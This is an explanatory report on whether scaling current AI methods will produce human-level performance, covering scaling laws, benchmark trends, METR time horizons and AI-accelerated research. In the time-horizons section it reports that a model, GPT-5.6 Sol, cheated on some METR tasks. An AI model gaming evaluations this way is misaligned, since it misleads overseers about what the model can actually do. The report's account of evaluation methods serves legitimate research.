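# Will scaling today's machine learning produce human-level performance? The evidence from reasoning, world models and investment

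## What is being asked, and what the terms mean

In deep learning, engineers design a neural network with many layers, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights, called parameters, until its errors on a body of data are small. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built this way. Since about 2020, AI companies have improved such systems largely by scaling them, which means using more parameters, more data and more computing power. Some researchers expect present methods to match or exceed people if given enough of all three. Others think that models which handle text and images still reason unreliably and lack a dependable internal picture of how the world works, and that more computing power won't fix either problem. Some of these sceptics also argue that AI companies and their investors promote the optimistic view because they depend on it financially.

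Much of this disagreement comes from people using the same terms differently. "Scaling", "human-level" and "world model" each have several meanings, so people who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different questions.

### How companies build a current model

A large language model is essentially a transformer, a type of network for processing sequences that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. In pretraining, the transformer receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence beginning "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", where "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. The training program compares the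 output with the actual next token, uses an algorithm called back-propagation to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. It repeats this over a vast quantity of web pages, books and transcripts. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer.

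Pretraining alone produces a system that continues text. Companies then train it further on conversations and human judgements so that it answers questions and follows instructions. To provide the judgements, a worker picks the best of several replies, and the training program adjusts the system's weights to make similar replies more likely.

Engineers let the model take in pictures by connecting it to a vision encoder, a second network that typically cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers like those the transformer uses for tokens. The language part then processes patches and words in one sequence. The combined system is called a multimodal model. Connecting the two parts makes mistakes harder to diagnose, because a wrong answer about a picture can come from the encoder, which may have dropped the relevant detail, or from the language part, which may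 have received the detail but reasoned badly about it.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can verify, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. Success earns a reward, and training strengthens whatever led to it. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through intermediate steps before answering. The news site Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining.

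After training, a model's weights stay fixed, but developers can still increase the computing power used for each answer, called inference compute. They can allow a longer chain of reasoning, or several attempts with a rule for choosing among them. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and extra attempts. The same weights can get quite different scores in different harnesses.

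### Narrow and broad scaling

"Scaling" has a narrow and a broad sense, and the answer to this report's question could easily be no for the first and yes for the second. In the narrow sense, scaling means making the same recipe larger, as in the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The broad sense also includes the stages and tools companies have added since, such as the vision encoder, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and heavy use of compute at inference.

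Some famous sceptical statements concern only the narrow sense. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Someone could agree with that and still expect OpenAI or Google to get there by their current route. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. Leading companies no longer train on language alone, so that claim does not apply to the models they now sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has gone back to research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, allows that existing techniques might scale all the way with some innovation, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. Whether that makes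 him for or against scaling depends on which sense of the word is meant.

The broad sense of scaling also needs a limit, or any future success will count as a success for scaling. A reasonable limit is to include systems that add to a pretrained transformer and exclude those that replace it. LeCun's preferred design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the individual words or pixels. It is also deep learning, but it falls outside broad scaling. The distinction is less clear for hybrids. Some start-ups want to combine language models with explicit symbolic rules, and a chatbot that uses a calculator program for arithmetic is already a modest hybrid of that kind.

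### Human-level at what, and compared with whom

"Human-level performance" means little unless we specify which tasks and which people we mean. In the weakest sense, it means that a model scores as well as people on one test. Such results are common. The Yale Review cites a report in *Nature* that AI systems nearly match or exceed people at reading comprehension, image classification and competition mathematics. But people who write tests for humans assume that no test-taker has memorised large parts of the internet, and sometimes a model's training data contain the exact questions.

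On a stronger reading, human-level performance means matching people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has reported that the leading models, including other companies' models, are approaching the quality of industry experts' work on several "economically valuable" tasks. But several tasks are far less than most work, and a task with clear instructions and a gradable result is easier to test than a whole job. A system could still meet this standard with odd gaps in its abilities, because an employer can arrange the work around them.

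On the strongest reading, human-level performance means doing every cognitive task with the flexibility of a person. This is roughly what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese adaptation of an English article, describes as humanlike problem-solving in any field and on any task. A system that persistently failed at even one kind of task would not qualify. On all these readings, the standard also depends heavily on whether the system is compared with experts, ordinary adults or young children.

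DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much the readings can differ. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, and does so better than any human scientist, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. But it cannot take a school word problem as input, such as this one: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, five of them rather small. How many does he have? A child who ignores the remark about size gets 190.

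That is unsurprising, since AlphaFold's makers built it for one job. Language models are more puzzling because they accept both the research problem and the school problem. The kiwi question comes from Apple researchers, who found in 2025 that irrelevant remarks like this substantially lowered the scores of every model they tested. Those models are now old, and it takes newer tests to show whether newer models share the weakness. The wider pattern, in which a system does very well on some problems and fails on similar ones, is called "jagged intelligence".

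### World models

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives and choose the best one before it acts. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how, in the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks using a model that its programmer had written by hand. The article adds that handmade models did not work in realistic settings, and that by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model".

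The modern definition has two parts, a state and a rule for how the state changes. Write s for the state of an environment, a for an action and t for the time step. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the rule as

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

Given the present state and an action, the rule assigns a probability to each possible next state. The agent usually cannot see the state directly and has to infer it from its actions and observations so far. An observation, such as a camera image, may leave a lot out. A world model is a learned approximation of both the state and the rule. For a glass near the edge of a table, the state includes where the glass is and what it is made of, and the rule gives the result of pushing it. The model can predict several steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back into the rule with another action. Planning means comparing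 the futures predicted for different actions. Errors compound because each step starts from the previous step's mistakes.

Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an added predictive module of this kind in 1990, but his 2018 paper with David Ha made the idea influential in deep learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one network in the 2018 system compressed each 64 × 64 image into 32 numbers, which served as the state. A second network predicted how those numbers would change after an action. The controller could then practise inside the predicted game and carry its skill over to the real one. The world model in LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence likewise fills in missing information about the present state and predicts plausible future states under imagined actions. A world model has to represent only what matters for prediction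 and control.

Ha and Schmidhuber built their world model explicitly, so they knew where it was. Nobody builds one into a language model, and the dispute is whether the network forms one on its own because it helps predict text. Sutskever thinks it does. He argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict it well "is learning a world model". Behaviour alone can't confirm this. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. They instead look inside the network for a simple function, usually a linear one, that converts its internal activity into the state of the world. Their definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, so a network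 can satisfy it by representing the current state without any rule for how actions change it, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's model had both.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the term "world model" "has become a buzzword" without an agreed definition. She finds more use in a scale devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which grades models by the questions they can be used to answer. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. In early 2025 Mitchell saw signs of maps, and perhaps of orreries, in language models, but little evidence of simulators.

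By 2026, 蒋 reports, she was saying that the term had come to stand for everything that AI systems lack. People who build world models criticize the term too. The Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes Fei-Fei Li, founder of the start-up World Labs, calling it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and LeCun calling it a buzzword. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves an agent's results, so *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that progress in one sense is not comparable with progress in the other. DeepMind's Genie 3, for instance, turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. An agent can act in that scene, but this is different from having a model inside the agent that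 predicts what the agent's actions will do.

### The sceptical argument and what would refute it

With the terms fixed, the case against scaling comes down to three premises:

1. Current models lack robust reasoning and robust world models.
2. Human-level performance requires both.
3. Scaling will not supply them.

If all three premises hold, and their terms keep the same meaning throughout, scaling will not produce human-level performance. Defending the second premise for every cognitive task, for example, does not establish it for most paid work. Refuting one premise defeats the argument but does not show that scaling will succeed, because something else could be missing. Mitchell suggests metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it does and doesn't know.

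The claim is about current models, so a failure by a 2023 model does not support it in late 2026. Mitchell (2023) wrote in *AI’s challenge of understanding the world* that AI systems seemed to lack rich internal models of the world. Zidan and colleagues (2026) make much the same criticism and add that the systems are weak at causal reasoning and have trouble with long plans. To refute the claim about reasoning, researchers would have to show that today's models keep their accuracy about as well as people do when testers reword a problem, insert an irrelevant fact or change the setting, on problems absent from the training data. To refute the claim about world models, they would have to find a representation of state inside the network, show that the network uses it to produce answers, and show that it changes correctly when an action changes the world. Finding some world model would not settle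 the matter. Sutskever believes that next-word training produces one, but he also says that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The claim that human-level performance requires a world model would be refuted if a system worked at human level across the relevant range of tasks using only disconnected rules of thumb. If matching people on a single test is enough, that has arguably happened. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets, but its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of them. How far the premise holds may therefore depend on how much of the work is unfamiliar. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* argues that sweeping a floor or driving a car requires a physical conception of the world that symbols cannot fully capture, but leaves open whether that conception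 has to be a formal world model. The premise also becomes impossible to refute if researchers infer a world model from any sufficiently competent behaviour, because every competent system then has one by definition.

The claim about scaling is a forecast. Steady gains toward the human level on the robustness tests just described, as companies scale their models, would count heavily against it, and reaching that level would refute it. The narrow version would be refuted only if the gains came from size and data alone, but the broad version would be refuted even if they depended on reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. According to Quanta Magazine, DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form inside the network if it is trained on enough video, 3D simulation and other multimodal data. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's size, data and computing power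 to its prediction error, don't settle the question, because a model's average error can fall while its reasoning stays brittle. A gap that persists over several generations of models would support the forecast, as would a sound argument that the training method cannot close it. The premises are also connected, because if models lacked robust reasoning in 2023 and have it now, that change is evidence against the forecast.

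The separate charge about investors is that confidence in scaling reflects what they expect more than what researchers have measured. This is plausible given the money involved, as the Associated Press describes investors committing trillions of dollars to leading developers. But the charge concerns why people hold a belief, and the belief could still be true. If the charge holds, it is a reason to discount forecasts from people who are raising money, but it does not change the test results. The same discount applies to sceptics. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion for world models, and Transformer quotes its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicting that every company would soon "call itself a world model to raise funding". Confidence that rose with funding when results did not improve would support the charge. Equal confidence among researchers with no financial stake,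 for reasons they can show, would count against it.

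## What scaling has delivered so far

Researchers who expect scaling to succeed rely mostly on its record. Over several decades, methods that could use more computing power have overtaken methods that could not. Since 2020, engineers have been able to predict from small training runs how far a bigger run will reduce a language model's errors. Scores on tests of ability have also climbed since then, lately at a faster rate. These scores are the most relevant evidence on human-level performance, but also the hardest to interpret.

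### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that because the cost of computation has fallen exponentially, methods that improve with more computation get better without any change to their design, while methods built on expert knowledge improve only as fast as people can add to them. Researchers tend to overlook this because their computing power hardly changes during a single project.

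The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion with a fairly simple search algorithm running on special hardware, after other programmers had tried to build grandmasters' knowledge into their programs. In Go, the program AlphaGo relied much less on expert knowledge than earlier programs, and its successor AlphaGo Zero did better by learning only from games against itself. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features from images replaced researchers' hand-written rules for detecting edges.

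In his bitter lesson, Sutton recommends search and learning in general, without singling out the transformer. LeCun's JEPA is also a learning method that would benefit from more computing power, so a researcher can accept the lesson and still think that language models are the wrong thing to scale. AlphaGo Zero needed a new training method as well as hardware, so it is an example of scaling only in the broad sense.

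### A law for prediction error

Sutton's lesson gives no numbers. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind supplied some. They trained over 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is the loss, the average over a text's tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. E is the error floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) interprets it as an estimate of the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains because people can continue most sentences in several reasonable ways. A/N^α is the extra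 error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited data. A and B set the scale of these errors, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

Hoffmann's team published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, the loss falls to about 1.81, which halves the part above the floor. The geometric average of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, according to *Agentic Large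 Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, dispute the original paper's constants. They recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of points in a published chart, then refitted the same formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. One of the original paper's lead authors has since explained that its fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The original paper also rounded β down from 0.2849, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

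| Constants | Parameters and tokens | Floor | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.69 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.82 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

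With the new constants, the same hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 0.09 instead of 0.12. The new constants also remove an inconsistency in the original paper. If a company with a fixed budget makes its model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, the size term shrinks by about α per cent and the data term grows by about β per cent, so the best split makes αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, the new constants make both sides about 0.028. The published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which imply that Hoffmann's team should have used a smaller model and more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit calls for about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with its two other estimation methods.

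The main finding holds despite the dispute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the computing power used for training. Because α and β are nearly equal, that exponent is close to one half, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently checked the same chart and also got an exponent of about 0.5, with a margin of uncertainty more than forty times wider than Hoffmann's team reported.

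The constants also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for the same budget, the original team's formula puts the best size at 40 billion parameters on one dataset, while another of the team's methods gives 73 billion on a different dataset. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Companies also have to pay to run a model for its users, so many train a smaller model on far more data than the formula recommends. A company's best model is therefore not necessarily its largest, even when it has followed the scaling law closely.

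### Why the loss does not reveal which abilities appear

Most tokens in a text have little to do with reasoning, so a model can lower its average loss by getting better at names, spelling and style. In a long mathematical proof, a handful of tokens that barely affect the average may determine whether the argument works.

Even when a skill improves smoothly, success on a whole task can rise suddenly. Suppose a model must get twenty steps right to finish a task. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A researcher who recorded only finished tasks would see an ability appear, even though accuracy per step had risen by only nine percentage points. Conversely, a model sometimes improves at most steps but still fails the task every time because it never learned one of them.

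Hoffmann's formula also describes only pretraining. It has no term for reinforcement learning or inference compute, and it doesn't predict how well a model will handle pictures. Researchers have to test larger and better-trained models to find out what they can do.

### Test scores since 2024

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over long periods. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models usually master a benchmark almost as soon as it comes out, and a harder one with incomparable scores replaces it. The research institute Epoch AI tries to solve this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

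On this index, OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 143 in December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen almost linearly since reasoning models first appeared, by about 14 points a year. But because Epoch anchors the scale to two AI models, the scores don't measure how far a model is from human performance.

Mathematics has seen some of the fastest progress. In July 2025, Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath collection of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original set with a corrected one of 43 problems after finding errors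 in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys can cause correct solutions to be marked as failures, so some early scores may have been too low. Contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data) can make scores too high. Neither problem seems likely to account for most of the rise, but both make its exact size uncertain.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. It paid skilled people to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results. The curve has roughly this form:

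p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, k is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that the model worked for an hour.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the rate of growth is probably more reliable than any single horizon. In early 2026, estimates from a separate benchmark, WeirdML, showed a similar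 doubling time of about five months, but horizons almost four times as long.

The choice of a 50% success rate also matters a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers give a k of about 0.58, and on the same curve the model would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for an employer who can easily check the work, but even 90% is often too low for work that nobody checks.

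By the spring of 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. It could only say that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so there is very little evidence for that end of the curve.

In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, its horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Counting cheated runs as failures may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while leaving them out may remove the hardest tasks, where cheating is most likely. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

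In November 2026 METR released new results that include much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. For the longest tasks, though, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need, so these measurements depend more on judgement than those for the original tasks.

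### Where the recent gains came from

Progress sped up around the time that companies changed their training methods, which suggests that size alone does not explain it. Epoch AI finds that progress on its index became about 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. Since September 2024, models without reasoning training have gained about 6 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 14 for the overall frontier. This suggests that the newer methods account for more than half of the recent pace, but the comparison is not controlled, because companies have also stopped putting their best efforts into models without reasoning.

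Size alone produced less than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might bring 50% time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Companies did both, and progress was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

Inference compute accounts for a large part of what current models can do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning. Its 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, far below the many hours that leading models reach when they can reason at length. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ from METR's. The test also shows that models' ability to answer directly has improved quickly. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted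 horizons of about seven minutes by 2028 and about thirty minutes by the end of the decade.

More thinking time does not explain every gain, either. By OpenAI's own figures, its newer model Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Better algorithms were already contributing before reasoning models existed. Hoffmann's discovery was an algorithmic improvement, because companies could use it to decide how to divide the same budget between parameters and data. GPT-3 had received fewer than two tokens per parameter, close to the optimal amount under an earlier scaling law from 2020. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates that moving to Hoffmann's split was worth as much as 1.75 times the computing power for a model of GPT-2's scale, and about 4 times for PaLM, a Google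 model with 540 billion parameters.

On this evidence, the narrow version of the scaling hypothesis explains only part of the progress since 2024. The broad version looks much stronger, but broad scaling depends on people continuing to find improvements like these, and no scaling law predicts when they will.

### AI's contribution to AI research

Progress might accelerate if AI systems can find the improvements themselves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much it speeds up progress.

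Estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work rose during the autumn. In September 2026 the evidence did not yet establish that AI had doubled Anthropic's pace. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A more detailed study appeared in November, for which METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen staff.

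METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without help from AI.

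These findings don't show that computing power has stopped mattering. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, and METR found only that this growth had not sped up. The index covers well-defined tasks whose results are easy to check. METR also warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison.

Epoch's public index shows no such doubling. Its frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. One reason may be that the index leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The two indexes may also differ because they use different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's version includes more coding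 and other multi-step computer work, while high-level mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. If he is right, the pace of progress may have doubled in the kinds of work AI companies concentrate on, but not in every area.

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing. Even an honest estimate of personal productivity does not carry over to a whole company. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name, considers the case where the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If a researcher spends half the day coding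 and half on other work that takes as long as before, instant coding can at most double the output.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could help other companies go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's estimate of about a twofold acceleration at Anthropic is currently the best public one, but it covers one company over one year.

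### Data, chips and power

The scaling law shows why growth must eventually become difficult. A second hundredfold increase in computing power, after the one in the worked example, would require 140 trillion tokens and ten thousand times Chinchilla's computing power. It would lower the loss only from about 1.81 to 1.75, using Hoffmann's published constants.

With chips of a given efficiency, a hundred times more computing takes a hundred times more electricity, whether a company runs more chips or runs the same chips for longer. If better chips did ten times as much computing per unit of electricity, the company would still need ten times the electricity. A company that quadrupled its training compute every year would need a little over three years for each hundredfold increase, and it would have to obtain the chips, the power stations and the money in that time.

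Data limits are less rigid than token counts suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which models trained on higher-quality text needed fewer tokens per parameter. Reinforcement learning also produces much of its own training material, but only where a program can check the answer. A shortage of good text could therefore be more serious for history or law than for mathematics.

Reinforcement learning also becomes harder to scale as its share of training compute grows. When it uses 1% of a company's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. When it uses half, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR's November results do not yet clearly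 show that slowdown, as some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

In the most recent assessment from inside an AI company, METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. METR was not confident in this assessment, which had changed several times during the investigation, and Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. A one-year forecast is also weak evidence on whether scaling can continue through two more hundredfold increases.

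### Work that is harder to mark

The strongest trends all come from tasks with checkable answers. This makes the results more reliable, but companies train their models most heavily on these tasks, so success on them may overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

METR's November update includes some tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks test abilities that an AI system would need to direct research. These are only a few tests, and METR's staff judged the evaluations by their own standards, but a difference in standards is unlikely to explain why they found none useful.

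In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is wider still in ordinary work. Using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, he finds that it completes much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends would suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring neat tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real work is messier. Four months is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Even so, the data provide evidence from actual research work, which METR's original tasks could not.

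Models may also be worse than people at learning from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether an AI system improves with repeated play. The first results suggest that current models struggle to do so. To improve over months as a person does in a new job, a model with fixed weights has to rely on whatever notes it can keep and use.

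### What extrapolation can establish

A steady trend in a measurement is decent evidence of where it will go in the near future. Hoffmann's team fitted its formula mostly to small models, then trained one about four times larger than most of the range it had used, and the recommended ratio of data to parameters held up. A straight line drawn through the Epoch index in early 2025 would have predicted its September 2026 value fairly well.

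Longer extrapolations depend heavily on small differences in the growth rate. Starting from a 16-hour horizon in the spring of 2026, a doubling time of 131 days gives a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in late 2028, while a doubling time of seven months gives the spring of 2030. Both dates are soon, but the prediction concerns 50% success on well-specified tasks, mostly in software. Reliable performance in most jobs could come years later or require something that the trend does not measure. The data would also fit a curve that is about to flatten, because such a curve looks exponential until the flattening begins.

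Forecasters also can't extend a trend from one ability to another without further argument. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models had outperformed people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks. A forecaster who treated that test as a measure of general language ability would have badly overestimated what the models could do.

The record so far is some evidence against the sceptics' third premise, that scaling will not supply robust reasoning and world models, but does not refute it. Broad scaling has delivered large gains for several years, including on mathematics problems that almost no model could solve in 2025, which makes it harder to argue that a fixed barrier lies just ahead. However, the premise is about robustness, which average scores do not measure.

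## Tests of reasoning in text and puzzles

Researchers test robustness by taking a kind of problem that a model can solve and changing one thing about it. Some tests change the names, numbers or wording but keep the logic the same. Others make the problem bigger under the same rules. A model that has learned the method should be as accurate with new names as with old ones, and its accuracy on bigger problems should fall no faster than the extra work explains. Programs generate the new versions, so the exact questions are unlikely to be in the training data. For many puzzles, a program can also check every step of the answer.

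### New names, new numbers and irrelevant remarks

The best-known test of surface changes is GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh released in October 2024. They turned 100 school word problems from a popular benchmark, GSM8K, into templates and filled each one with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Average accuracy fell by between 0.3 and 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%.

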